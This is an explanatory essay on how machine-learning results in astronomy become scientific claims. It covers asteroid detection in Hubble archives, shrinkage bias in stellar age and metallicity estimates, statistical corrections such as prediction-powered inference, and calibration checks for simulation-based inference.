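# Validity, Opacity and Trust in Machine-Learning Astronomy

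## How a machine-learning result becomes an astronomical claim

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Astronomers use it to find objects in images, sort them into types and estimate physical properties such as mass. Researchers' use of such methods for data analysis has grown about tenfold over the past decade, according to *AI Reaches for the Stars* (Offner 2026). Astronomers and philosophers of science disagree about how machine learning affects the evidence for a claim. Some regard a trained model as new equipment that needs testing like any other. Others think it changes what is required to justify a claim about the universe.

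### Asteroid trails in the Hubble archive

When the Hubble Space Telescope photographs galaxies, nebulae or star clusters, an asteroid sometimes crosses the field during the exposure and leaves a streak, usually curved because Hubble is orbiting the Earth. Kruk, García Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Hubble Asteroid Hunter*, searched for these streaks in 37,323 archived images taken between 2002 and 2021.

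The astronomers cut each image into quarters and put 132,878 of the pieces on Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research. In about a year, 11,482 volunteers gave nearly 1.8 million answers to the question of whether a piece showed an asteroid trail. Ten people looked at each piece, and the astronomers counted a trail as found if more than half said yes. This gave 1,488 trails, in about 1% of the pieces.

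Kruk and colleagues then used those trails to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that training tunes until the outputs match the right answers. The examples a model learns from are its training set, and the answer attached to each example is its label. When trained on asteroid trails alone, the network also flagged cosmic rays (particles that leave marks when they strike the detector) and the arcs that appear when the gravity of a galaxy cluster bends the light of a galaxy behind it. The team therefore added 1,343 labelled cosmic rays, 698 arcs and 1,673 satellite trails, using tags that volunteers had left on the project's forum. The resulting model is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It also draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score. The astronomers used Google's AutoML Vision software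 to search for a suitable network design automatically instead of designing one themselves.

The network was tested on a held-out set, a random 15% of the labelled examples that were kept out of training. Another 15% were used to adjust the model during its development. Of the objects that the network classified as asteroid trails, 73.6% were trails according to the labels (its precision). It found 58.2% of the labelled trails (its recall). The network's output was not meant to be the finished catalogue, for which these figures would be poor.

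Kruk and colleagues ran the network on 149,292 pieces, both those the volunteers had seen and newer ones. It marked 2,041 trails, of which 997 were new. Three of the astronomers then looked at all 2,487 candidates from the volunteers and the network combined. They accepted 1,790, identified 410 as cosmic rays and rejected 287 that either had no trail or had one that not all three could confirm. They then removed 65 trails from observations that had been aimed at solar-system objects and set aside 24 cases of two trails crossing or nearly touching, which left 1,701.

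The last step used information from outside the images. For each trail, the team calculated, minute by minute, where known asteroids would have appeared from Hubble's position at the time, and accepted a match if the two paths agreed to within three arcseconds, less than a thousandth of a degree. They matched 670 trails to 454 known objects. The 1,031 unmatched trails are on average 1.6 magnitudes fainter, or less than a quarter as bright, and Kruk and colleagues conclude that they are probably asteroids nobody had recorded before.

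Three people examined each streak, and in 670 cases an orbit calculated from other observations puts an asteroid in the same place. These checks provide almost all the support for the claim that an asteroid crossed a particular image, and the network's score adds hardly any. The network brought the streak to people's attention, but the evidence would be just as good if someone had found it by chance.

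The paper also estimates that there are about 80 asteroids per square degree near the plane of the Earth's orbit, down to a certain faintness. This is a population inference, a conclusion about a group drawn from many individual results. Human inspection can remove false trails from those results, but it can't restore real ones that neither the volunteers nor the network flagged. Kruk and colleagues say that their method would probably miss any trail shorter than about one arcsecond, and that this is the main reason they found no trails from the slow, distant bodies beyond Neptune. Anyone who read the list as a census would wrongly conclude that such bodies are absent. The estimated density is also well below the 455 per square degree that Heinze and colleagues reported in 2019 from a telescope on the ground. Kruk and colleagues attribute the gap to observing conditions, since the other team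 watched a single field directly opposite the Sun, where asteroids should be most numerous.

### Selection, measurement and inference

The Hubble network selected what people would check. Such selection is common in work on old archives. The Chandra X-ray Observatory's *Unearthing the Hidden Universe* (2026) describes a program that looks for cavities, the enormous bubbles that jets from a black hole blow in the hot gas around it. Astronomers trained the program on simulated images from Chandra, NASA's X-ray space telescope, and then ran it on real ones. It recovered 93 of the 97 cavities already known in galaxies and all 14 in clusters of galaxies, and it found seven new pairs. Seven pairs are few enough for astronomers to examine one at a time. A bad selector wastes their time and misses discoveries, but it seldom puts a false claim into the literature, because people check what it selects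 before they publish.

In measurement, there are too many objects for anyone to check, so the model's output enters the catalogue as it is. The support for any one entry is the model's record on other objects whose labels astronomers already had. Another Chandra result shows this on a small scale. Theory predicts that thick clouds of gas bury about 30% or more of actively feeding black holes, but astronomers had identified only about 11% as deeply buried in the deepest X-ray image ever taken. A team trained and tested a model on 210 known cases, with a success rate of about 90%, and then applied it to a further group of likely ones. The model identified 67 more as deeply buried, which brought the fraction closer to the prediction.

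A model with a 90% success rate can still get a fraction badly wrong, because the estimate depends on how many objects are misclassified in each direction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 black holes are buried, and that a model classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will find 90 of the buried ones, but it will also misclassify 90 of the other 900 as buried, giving a total of 180, nearly double the true number. Astronomers can correct for this if they know both error rates and have reason to think that the rates hold for the new objects as well as for the old ones. Agreement with theory is weaker support here than it seems, since errors of this kind would also push a low fraction upwards.

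The remaining role is inference, in which a model estimates quantities that nobody can observe directly. As Offner points out, astronomers have to work out density, temperature and mass from the light a telescope records, with the help of a physical model. In simulation-based inference, they run many simulations with different known values, convert each into the observation a telescope would have made, and train a model to recover the values from the observation. Cosmologists have used thousands of simulated universes in this way to narrow down the nature of dark matter and how fast the universe expands. Algorithms can play a similar role in the study of black holes, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses estimates of mass and spin.

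Here the labels are the values that the researchers chose for their simulations, so they are known exactly, whereas a volunteer in the Hubble project may mistake a cosmic ray for an asteroid. But the simulations can be inaccurate in many other ways. Testing the model on held-out simulations shows that it can recover the values used to make them, and there is no real universe with known values to test it on. Support for an inferred quantity therefore depends on how closely the simulations resemble the sky and on estimates of the same quantity from other methods.

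A program's role depends more on the claim being made than on the program itself. The same asteroid network is used for selection when the claim is about one streak, and it contributes to a measurement when somebody divides the number of streaks by the area of sky.

### Why nobody can check everything

According to the Chandra observatory's account, researchers "carefully verify and interpret every result" before it enters the scientific record. That standard is reasonable for seven pairs of cavities, but the newest telescopes produce too much data for researchers to meet it.

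The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky in June 2026. According to NSF, the US science agency that funds it jointly with the Department of Energy, the telescope takes about a thousand images a night, or some 10 terabytes of data, and produces up to 7 million alerts. An alert is a notice that something has appeared, moved or changed in brightness. The first public batch, on 24 February 2026, contained 800,000. Software systems called brokers use machine learning to filter, sort and classify the alerts before they reach scientific teams (Groff and Suter, 2026, *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine*). Having ten volunteers look at each alert from one full night would require 70 million answers, roughly forty times as many as the Hubble project's volunteers gave in a year.

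Rubin's alerts mostly require selection, whereas the catalogues from Euclid, a European Space Agency space telescope, require measurement on a scale at which people can do little of the work themselves. Euclid's first major release, on 12 November 2026, covers more than 900 million galaxies and includes spectra (light split by wavelength) of more than 160 million sources (Panyos 2026, *Euclid mission lays the foundation for its best-ever 3D map*). Looking at each galaxy for one second, without breaks, would take a person 28 years. The release covers only 14% of the planned survey (Leroy and Escoffier 2026, *Télescope spatial Euclid*). The products that cosmologists need for their own inferences are due in June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*).

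### Is this only an engineering problem?

Automation on this scale needs good engineering, but *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) argues that good engineering is not enough. The paper, by an astronomer and two philosophers, says that scientists often treat AI as "a purely engineering challenge", a matter of smoother workflows and faster output, when it also raises questions that better algorithms alone cannot settle. These include what it is to understand a phenomenon, what makes something a discovery and more than a correct prediction, and when AI is an exploratory tool and when it is part of the chain of evidence. AI is an exploratory tool when it finds a streak for people to look at, and part of the chain of evidence when it supplies a number that nobody will check.

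Ting and colleagues compare AI to computer simulations. They recall that two decades ago, some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations as not doing real theory. Astronomers now accept simulations, know their limits and still check them against observations. Ting and colleagues think AI may follow the same path, provided astronomers work out norms for validating it. But they also think the parallel has a limit: "We are not simply adopting better instruments."

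The best reply to worries about opacity is that a model is one more instrument. Most astronomers who use a telescope's camera could not explain the solid-state physics by which its chip turns light into electric charge, and they don't need to. They point the camera at sources of known brightness, record how it responds and correct for its faults. If the readings are right across the range that matters, they are entitled to rely on them. Doboszewski and Elder note that people can come to trust an instrument without knowing how it works. They describe this as a familiar point in the philosophy of experiment, where the philosopher Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes is a standard reference. They extend it to simulations and machine learning, which they would judge by performance within a wider body of methods. Some researchers who make images of black holes already think of their imaging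 algorithms as part of the telescope, since the scattered radio dishes would produce no picture without the algorithms. On this view, whether to believe a model's result is an engineering question about calibration.

The instrument view is more convincing on part of this question. Ting and colleagues argue that AI is more than an instrument by pointing to systems that process language and answer queries, and whose output needs interpreting. That description fits a chatbot but not a network that draws boxes around streaks, and most of the models that find and measure objects in the sky are closer to the streak-finding network.

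A more serious difficulty for the instrument view is that calibration requires sources whose true values are known. A camera chip gives the same signal for the same light, whether it comes from a lamp or a galaxy, and physics explains why. A trained network comes with no such guarantee for objects unlike its training examples. This does little harm in selection, because people check the results as they go and so continually recalibrate the model. In inference, there may be no real object with a known answer. Doboszewski and Elder accept this limit and would trust machine learning in black hole imaging only where other methods provide independent checks. The dispute then depends on how often such checks exist. Engineers can settle the matter where checks are plentiful, but where there are none, astronomers need some reason other than a better network to believe the result.

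Many astronomers are uneasy about this. Offner, who builds such models, writes that "Black boxes are fundamentally anathema to science", and in a 2024 American Astronomical Society survey of nearly five hundred astronomers, half were somewhat or very concerned about using AI to analyse data. Their unease mixes three questions that have different answers. Validity concerns what astronomers can conclude about a model's results on the real sky from the tests it has passed. Opacity concerns whether they can have good reason to believe a result when nobody can follow the steps that led to it. Trust concerns how a scientific community comes to accept such a result, and who is responsible if it is wrong.

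## What a held-out test proves, and how small biases add up

Astronomers usually justify a new model with a held-out test. A good score is evidence that the model will do about as well on further objects of the same kind, judged by labels of the same kind. If the labels contain an error, the model learns it, and the test can't expose it because the held-out labels contain it too. *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning* (2026) describes a network that uses one survey's labels to put stars from several surveys on a common scale. Astronomers can then compare stars across surveys, but the paper warns that any systematic error in those labels passes into the predictions, so the whole scale may be off.

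Even when the labels are right and the new objects come from the same population as the old ones, the average of many estimates can be wrong by far more than its error bar, though each estimate is as good as the data allow. Population inferences depend on such averages, so a model can pass its test and still lead astronomers to a false conclusion about the Galaxy.

### Two standards of success

In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) argue that people judge models by different standards in machine learning and in the natural sciences. Hogg, an astrophysicist, and Villar, a mathematician, describe themselves as both sceptics and practitioners of machine learning. In machine learning, they write, only the data exist, and a model is a success if it performs well on held-out data. Its internal values don't matter in themselves, and two networks with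 quite different values can make the same predictions. Engineers often stop training before the fit is as close as it could be, and anyone using a 23-layer network can switch to one with 42 layers without further analysis, which would make no sense if the internal values were supposed to describe something real.

Natural scientists want to know about things they can't observe directly, such as forces, the interior of the Sun or the dark matter around the Milky Way. They expect a theory not only to match the data but also to explain observations of several different kinds and fit with other well-supported theories. Hogg and Villar's main example is the discovery around 1930 that the universe is expanding. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's results mattered because they revealed something about the age and history of the universe and confirmed a prediction of general relativity, not because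 they let astronomers predict how fast a newly observed galaxy would be receding. A neural network that predicted the same speeds for held-out galaxies would not have been an important discovery.

Their other example is Johannes Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses. Hogg and Villar say that the older Ptolemaic system, which built each planet's path from circles, predicted new observations equally well, and that astronomers preferred Kepler's model because it fitted with a Sun-centred system and with Newton's gravity. In fact, Kepler's tables predicted the planets' positions considerably better than the older ones, and Newton published his theory almost eighty years after Kepler's ellipses. Their logical point still holds, because enough circles can reproduce an ellipse as closely as anyone likes, and astronomers then can't use held-out predictions to choose between the two models.

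In the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, Ting (2026) rejects such a sharp contrast between physical theory and machine learning. Newton's law of gravity let astronomers predict where planets would be without a table of every position, and in Ting's view a learning algorithm also aims to find general rules that hold in new situations. On this view, a physical theory and a neural network differ in how much they assume and how much they take from the data. That is a fair account of what machine learning can aim for, but Hogg and Villar object to what its users accept as proof. The textbook partly supports their objection with a chapter on the errors that arise when a model treats noisy measurements as exact. Whichever view is right, a model that does well on held-out data can still give a wrong answer about a population, and Hogg and Villar built a small experiment to show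 this.

### Good ages and a wrong conclusion

The simulation models stars in an imaginary galaxy. Each star has a known radius between 0 and 14, which represents the size of its orbit around the galaxy's centre. Its age is a random number centred on 14 minus the radius, with a spread of 2, and the simulation discards stars whose ages fall outside 0 to 14. Inner stars are therefore older on average than outer stars. Each star also has a simplified spectrum of 110 brightness values, which depends on its age, 14 other properties and random noise. The label is the star's age with a measurement error of about 1.

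Hogg and Villar trained a small neural network on 4,096 of these stars to estimate age from the spectrum, without giving it the radius. They tested it on 2,048 held-out stars and then applied it to 100,000 more. The same process generated all three sets, so there was no domain shift, meaning no difference between the training data and the data they applied the model to.

When Hogg and Villar compared the estimated ages with the labels in the held-out test, the points were noisy but followed a straight line through zero with a slope of one, and there was no evidence of strong bias for individual stars. They then grouped the 100,000 stars by radius and averaged their estimated ages, as an astronomer would to learn how the galaxy grew. The resulting relation between age and radius differed from the true one at both ends by about 30 standard errors. (The standard error is the typical random error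 of an average, and a gap of even five is almost never due to chance.) The labels of the 4,096 training stars gave a less precise relation, but it agreed with the true one. Hogg and Villar advise anyone who wants this relation to use the training set alone.

Hogg and Villar acknowledge that the spectra in this experiment contain little information about age, and that the bias shrinks as the information increases. But they point out that such weak signals are common in the study of stellar spectra.

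### Why the errors do not average out

A simpler case shows where the error comes from. Suppose that the training stars have a mean age of 8 billion years with a spread (standard deviation) of 2 billion, and that one feature of the spectrum measures age with a typical error of 2 billion. If the feature reads 12 for some star, the star may really be 12 billion years old, or it may be younger with a measurement that came out too high. Stars of 12 billion years are rare in the training set, so the second explanation is more likely. For bell-shaped distributions the best estimate is

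estimate = 8 + w × (measurement − 8), where w = spread² / (spread² + noise²).

Here w is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, so the estimate for this star moves only half way from 8 towards the measurement, to 10. A flexible model will learn this rule if its training minimises the squared error. The rule works well for individual stars, reducing the typical error from 2 billion years to 1.4 billion.

Now suppose that an astronomer selects 10,000 stars from one part of the Galaxy, whose true ages have a mean of 10 billion years and a spread of 1 billion. Their measured ages average 10, so their estimated ages average 8 + ½ × 2 = 9. The estimates have a spread of about 1.12, which is half the square root of 1² + 2². Dividing that by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard error of about 0.011. The astronomer would report a mean age of 9.00 ± 0.01 billion years, about 90 standard errors below the true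 mean. Averaging cancels the random measurement errors but not the pull towards 8, so adding more stars would shrink the standard error and leave the bias at 1 billion years.

The held-out test misses this bias because it groups stars by their estimated age. Stars with an estimated age of 9 have an average true age of 9, as a plot of labels against estimates will confirm, but the same model gives stars with a true age of 10 an average estimate of 9. The test therefore supports using the estimate for a single star drawn from the whole population, or the average for that population. It does not support the average for a group that astronomers selected by a property the model never received, such as radius in Hogg and Villar's experiment. Adding radius to the inputs could remove the bias there, but only because the network would learn the relation from the 4,096 training stars and reproduce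 it for the other 100,000, so those stars would add little evidence of their own.

In Bayesian terms, the training set acts as a prior, a statement of which ages are likely before anyone looks at the star. Each estimate is the average of a posterior, the distribution of possible ages given the data. Hogg and Villar stress that nothing is wrong with this prior, which describes the stars correctly as a whole. The mistake is to average 10,000 estimates as if they were independent measurements when they all contain the same prior.

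*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting 2024) derives the same factor w by a different route. Statisticians have long known that noise in the input of a regression flattens the fitted line, an effect they call attenuation bias. Ting showed that it persists even when the training examples evenly cover the whole range and have perfect labels, and that a larger training set does not reduce it. Astronomers often blame poor labels or a shortage of extreme examples, so they may try remedies that can't work. For a single spectral feature that varies by 10% from star to star, the estimates shrink by 1% when the noise is a hundredth of the star's brightness, and by half when it is a tenth. Real spectra have many features that change together, and combining them weakens the effect. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*,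 Ting (2025) tested neural networks with thousands of adjustable values and found that they shrank their estimates just as a straight-line fit does.

### The same bias in real catalogues

Bias can look small when a model is tested on real stars. *Estimating stellar metallicities from Gaia DR3 XP data using LAMOST DR10* (Srivastava, Niedzielski and Smiljanic, 2026) estimates metallicity, a star's content of elements heavier than helium, from coarse spectra recorded by Gaia, a European spacecraft. The labels came from LAMOST, a Chinese telescope that takes more detailed spectra. On 239,588 held-out stars, the average error was 0.052 dex, a logarithmic unit in which 0.05 is a difference of about 12%. The errors that were too high and too low nearly cancelled out, leaving a bias of only 0.0004 dex.

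They then applied the model to 46 open clusters. The stars in a cluster formed together from the same gas, so their metallicities should be nearly identical. In many clusters, however, the estimates rose to a peak for stars of intermediate colour and fell again for redder ones. This false peak was typically 0.07 dex high. Srivastava and colleagues trace it to the training stars, in which temperature and metallicity are correlated because of how the Galaxy evolved. A coarse spectrum mostly shows temperature, so the model estimates metallicity partly from temperature, which helps for a star picked at random but is misleading inside a cluster. They gave extra weight to rare combinations of colour, brightness and metallicity during training, which lowered the peak but did not remove it.

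For one star, an error of 0.07 dex is no larger than the random scatter. Averaging 100 stars of the same colour would reduce the scatter to about 0.007 dex, and the false peak would then be ten times the error bar. An astronomer could easily mistake it for a discovery about how clusters form.

The same catalogue gives a believable answer to a population question. Srivastava and colleagues find that metallicity in the outer disc of the Milky Way falls by 0.058 dex for each kiloparsec (about 3,260 light years) from the centre, and three studies based on other data found 0.052, 0.056 and 0.060. Their model accounts for 94% of the variance in the held-out labels. In the simple case above, that would correspond to a w of about 0.94, and the measured decline would be about 6% too shallow. The difference, 0.004 dex per kiloparsec, is twice the quoted uncertainty but too small to stand out among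 the other studies. Hogg and Villar's claim that machine learning "simply cannot be used" for such purposes without substantial mistakes is too strong for metallicities near the middle of the range, where even a coarse spectrum is informative, but it is closer to the truth at the extremes. Compared with the GALAH survey, the model's estimates are 0.2 to 0.4 dex too high for stars with a hundredth of the Sun's iron, though compared with the APOGEE survey they are off by only about 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues recommend treating the lowest values as lower bounds on metallicity, but where the estimates are too high, as in the GALAH comparison, they are upper bounds.

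Astronomers often care most about the extremes. The most metal-poor stars are relics of the Milky Way's formation, and Ting's simulations suggest that a network working from ten informative points in a noisy spectrum would overestimate the metallicity of such a star about threefold. Astronomers could then mistake a member of the Galaxy's ancient halo for an ordinary star of its thick disc. Age estimates are also biased, making the oldest stars appear too young and the youngest too old. *Stellar age determination using deep neural networks* (2026) combines the age distributions of individual stars to estimate cluster ages, which agree with earlier work for older clusters but are systematically too high for younger ones. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but faults in the underlying stellar models could too.

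Repeating the analysis with a different network is a poor check for bias. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of the Age Inferences of Red Giant Stars* (Tayar, Mankowski and colleagues, 2026) estimated ages for 351,995 stars while varying the network's size, its design and its training set. Changing the size or design made little difference. The choice of training set mattered somewhat more, and the oldest, coolest and most metal-poor stars were the most sensitive to all these choices. A bias that comes from noisy inputs and the mix of training stars will affect every good network in much the same way, so agreement between networks is not evidence that the bias is absent.

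### Correcting an average with labelled examples

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to use a large set of predictions without having to trust them, given a smaller sample with reliable labels. An astronomer averages the predictions for the whole group, then adds the average of label minus prediction in the labelled sample. If the predicted ages are a billion years too low, this second average will be about a billion years, and adding it removes the bias. The method works with any model, whatever its errors, provided the model wasn't trained on the labelled sample.

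This correction adds random error. The squared standard error of the result is the variance of label minus prediction divided by the number of labelled stars, plus the variance of the predictions divided by the number of stars in the group. Suppose the astronomer has exact ages for 400 of the 10,000 stars in the example. Label minus prediction has a standard deviation of 1.12 billion years, so the standard error is the square root of 1.25/400 + 1.25/10,000, or 0.057 billion years. The correction removes the bias, but the 400 labels alone would have given a smaller standard error of 0.05, because the ages in the group have a standard deviation of only 1 and subtracting a poor prediction from each label adds more noise than it removes.

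With a better feature, whose noise is 0.5 instead of 2, w rises to 0.94 and the difference between label and prediction varies by only 0.47. The standard error falls to about 0.026, which would otherwise require nearly 1,500 labels. The correction is still necessary, because the uncorrected average would be 9.88, which is off by 11 standard errors.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that later work made the method more efficient. One way is to give the predictions less than full weight. In the example with the noisy feature, multiplying them by 0.38 in both steps lowers the standard error to 0.045, slightly below that from the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested their method on real images by estimating the fraction of galaxies that have spiral arms. They needed 189 labelled galaxies to reach a conclusion that would have taken 449 without predictions. *Cross-Prediction-Powered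 Inference* (2023) covers the case where an astronomer has no separate labels for training. The method divides the labelled galaxies into parts, trains on all but one and makes the correction with the part left out, repeating this for each part. For the spiral fraction, this gave narrower error bars than either the original method or the labels alone.

For this correction to work, the labelled stars must be a random sample of the group, or the astronomer must know how they differ from it. In the age example, suppose the 400 stars came from the ordinary held-out set, which represents the whole population, with its mean age of 8 billion years. Label minus prediction averages zero in that set, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 9 billion years. If the 400 stars came from the right group but were its younger members, with a mean age of 9 billion years, the correction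 would be half a billion years, which is half of what is needed.

Such samples are hard to get. Telescopes obtain detailed spectra most easily for bright, nearby stars, but measuring the age at twenty radii requires labelled stars at all twenty. Hogg and Villar doubt that corrections will work in general, because there are seldom enough labelled objects to measure the bias accurately. Statistical methods can help when the recorded data explain why some labels are missing. *Efficient Inference on High-Dimensional Linear Models with Missing Outcomes* (2023) studies a sample of galaxies in which 30.2% have no estimated stellar mass. Its method uses each galaxy's other properties to estimate its chance of having a mass estimate, then accounts for that chance in the analysis. Bias can remain if the chance also depends on something unrecorded.

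### Going back to the measurements

Hogg and Villar recommend combining objects through their likelihoods. The likelihood of an age is the probability that a star of that age would have produced the observed measurement. It depends on the star and the instrument, not on the mix of ages in the training set. In the example, an astronomer would treat the group's mean and spread as unknown and look for the values that best explain all 10,000 measurements together. With a single feature and known noise, the best value for the mean is the average of the measurements, which is 10, with a standard error of 0.022.

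| Method | Noise 2: mean age | Noise 2: standard error | Noise 0.5: mean age | Noise 0.5: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10,000 predictions | 9.00 | 0.011 | 9.88 | 0.011 |
| 400 exact labels alone | 10 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.050 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10 | 0.057 | 10 | 0.026 |
| Likelihoods of 10,000 measurements | 10 | 0.022 | 10 | 0.011 |

*Results for a group whose true mean age is 10 billion years. Mean ages are the values expected on average.*

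Likelihoods do best in this table and need no labels from the group, but they assume that the feature measures age in this group as it did in the training stars. Prediction-powered inference does not need this assumption. If the group has an unusual chemical composition that makes the feature read half a billion years too high, the answer will be 10.5 billion years, and observing more stars will not reveal the mistake.

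Most regressions do not produce likelihoods, because they predict age directly from the spectrum. Astronomers can instead train a model to predict the spectrum from the star's properties, then find the properties that best explain the observed spectrum. The calculation for a whole population is usually too hard to do exactly, so they approximate it with random samples. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) shows that the approximation can introduce its own bias, even when each part of the calculation is right on average.

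Ting's 2025 paper introduces LatentNN, a way to keep predicting labels directly from spectra. The method treats the true, noise-free spectrum of each training star as unknown and estimates it while training the network. Training penalises both errors in the predicted label and differences between the estimated and observed spectra, with each penalty scaled to the known size of the measurement errors. In tests on simulated spectra with 10 or 30 informative points, an ordinary network substantially compressed the range of metallicities at high noise, whereas LatentNN kept at least 95% of the true range. With only three informative points and the highest noise, LatentNN kept about half the range and the ordinary network kept a fifth. LatentNN needs good estimates of the noise and becomes unreliable when the noise exceeds about half the natural variation in the data. Ting had not yet reported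 results for a real survey.

Economists have the same problem when they use poverty estimates from satellite images to judge an aid programme, because shrinkage makes the places that received aid look more like those that did not. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) proposes a correction that requires no new labels. In the age example, an astronomer can correct the bias without new labels by plotting estimates against labels in the ordinary held-out set, finding the slope of one half, and doubling the distance between the group's average estimate and 8. This turns 9 back into 10, again assuming that the feature behaves the same way in both groups. The held-out set contains the information needed to find the bias, but the usual way of reading the test hides it.

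Removing the shrinkage makes the estimates for single stars worse. In the example, it means going back to the raw measurement, which raises the typical error from 1.4 billion years to 2 billion. The shrunken estimate is better for choosing one star to observe and the unshrunken one for averaging thousands, so catalogue publishers should say which kind they provide and, where possible, supply the likelihoods too.

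### Where flexibility makes a claim more cautious

Hogg and Villar defend machine learning in many other parts of research. They see little danger in using it to select objects for follow-up or to find outliers. They also accept it for decisions that a telescope's software must make immediately, as long as somebody preserves the exact version of the model so that later researchers can work out which objects it tended to miss. They object to emulators, which are fast learned approximations of expensive simulations, for a separate reason that concerns which surprising results get checked.

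Hogg and Villar's most interesting defence concerns the parts of an observation that astronomers aren't trying to study. The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the early universe, and every map of it also contains emission from the Milky Way and from distant radio galaxies. Cosmologists have to remove this foreground, but they don't need to explain it physically. The same goes for drifts in a detector's sensitivity. A model of these effects only has to describe the data well, which is what machine-learning models are trained to do. Hogg and Villar note that experiments using this approach to foregrounds have measured the parameters of the standard cosmological model to better than 1%.

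They also argue that the most flexible model is the most conservative choice for such confounders, the unwanted influences that could imitate the effect under study. Suppose an astronomer sees a slight dip in a star's brightness and suspects something passed in front of it. A drift in the detector might also have caused the dip. If the astronomer's model allows only for drift in a straight line, any curved drift will count as evidence for a passing object. A flexible model can fit curved drifts too, so if it still can't account for the dip, the case for a real event is stronger.

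If the astronomer fits the dip and the drift together, the error bar on the dip's depth reflects the difficulty of telling them apart. When the drift model can reproduce a fraction f of the dip's shape, measured by its variance, the uncertainty in the depth grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − f). If f is three quarters, the uncertainty doubles, and a depth that was six standard errors above zero is now only three. The claim is weaker because the data could not fully separate the two explanations, and the simpler model's error bar left this out.

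Fitting the flexible model first and subtracting it guards against false detections but not missed ones, because the model may remove most of a real dip along with the drift. Any dip that remains is still good evidence that something happened, but it will be too shallow. If no dip remains, an astronomer can't conclude that nothing passed in front of the star, since the model may have absorbed the signal. Astronomers can estimate how often this happens by adding artificial dips of known depth to the data and counting how many survive.

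## Checking the uncertainties that a model reports

Astronomers can also use artificial data to check error bars. They simulate data from chosen values, run the model on the data, and count how often the model's range contains the chosen value. This check matters most in simulation-based inference, where the model outputs a posterior, and a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the right answer.

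### From simulated data to a posterior

Suppose an astronomer wants to estimate the masses of two black holes from the gravitational waves, ripples in space-time, that they emitted as they merged. The astronomer first chooses a prior, for example that each mass is between 10 and 120 times the Sun's, and draws a pair of masses from it at random. A simulator then calculates the signal that such a merger would produce and adds noise like the detector's. Repeating the draw and the simulation, often millions of times, gives a collection of masses matched with simulated data. The astronomer trains a network on this collection to turn data into a posterior over the masses, and then gives it the real signal. Training can take days, but the trained network needs only seconds or minutes for each signal.

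In symbols, θ stands for the unknown quantities and x for the data. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as

p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(x),

where p(θ) is the prior, p(x|θ) is the likelihood and p(x) is the overall probability of the data. Many simulators can generate x from θ but offer no way to calculate p(x|θ), because too many different random events inside the simulation could have led to the same data. The network has to learn from examples what a formula would otherwise supply.

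Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested several ways of doing this, including neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation. In neural posterior estimation, the network outputs a density q(θ|x), and training maximises the average of log q(θ|x) over the simulated pairs, so that the network gives high probability to the values that produced the data. The logarithm becomes very negative when q is close to zero at the true value, so training penalises a posterior that misses the truth far more than one that is too wide. The density usually comes from a normalizing flow, which stretches and bends a simple bell curve in reversible steps, so that astronomers can calculate the density at any point.

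Neural ratio estimation turns the task into a classification. Half of the training pairs are genuine, and in the other half the data come from some other simulation. The network outputs d, the probability that a pair is genuine. For an ideal classifier,

d / (1 − d) = p(x|θ) / p(x),

and multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. If d is 0.8 for some pair of masses, the ratio is 4, and the data have made those masses four times as probable as they were before. If d is 0.5, the data have changed nothing.

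With unlimited simulations and perfect training, both methods would give the exact posterior. Real networks only approximate it, and a single posterior does not show how good the approximation is.

### Counting how often the truth falls inside

A 95% region is a range of values that contains 95% of the posterior probability, and astronomers usually choose the smallest such range. Its expected coverage is the probability that it contains the truth when somebody draws new parameters from the prior and simulates new data from them. With n fresh simulations, the estimate is

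coverage = (1/n) × Σ 1[θᵢ lies in the 95% region for xᵢ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not.

A model is overconfident if its 95% regions contain the true value in only 870 of 1,000 simulations. A well-calibrated model would average 950, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 6.9, so the shortfall of 80 is about 12 standard errors, far too large to be chance. If the posteriors are bell-shaped and not systematically too high or too low, their error bars should be about 30% wider. The same count would result if the widths were right but every posterior were shifted in one direction by about 0.8 of an error bar. To tell these faults apart, astronomers look at where in each posterior the true value falls. The true values pile up at one end if the posteriors are shifted and at both ends if they are too narrow.

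Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution. A region that is too small can exclude the correct value and mislead later research, whereas one that is too large only fails to exclude some wrong values. They therefore want methods to be conservative, with coverage at least as high as the stated probability. Conservative methods are sensible for ruling out theories, but an error bar that is too wide can hide a real discovery.

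### Every method was overconfident somewhere

Hermans and colleagues measured coverage on seven problems, two of them from astronomy. One was to infer a dark matter mass from the density of stars along a stellar stream, the trail left when the Milky Way pulls a cluster apart. This mass affects how clumps of dark matter disturb the stream. The other was to infer the masses of two merging black holes. The remaining five problems were an artificial exercise and simulations of particle collisions, a spreading infection, a queue, and predators and their prey.

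The team also tested sequential versions of the two methods above, which concentrate new simulations on values that seem to fit one observation. They added a sequential method that learns the likelihood, and two older methods that keep the simulations most similar to the observation. Each method received between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. The team measured the coverage of ordinary posterior and ratio estimation on at least 5,000 further simulations. The other methods have to start again for each observation, so the team ran them on 300 simulated observations.

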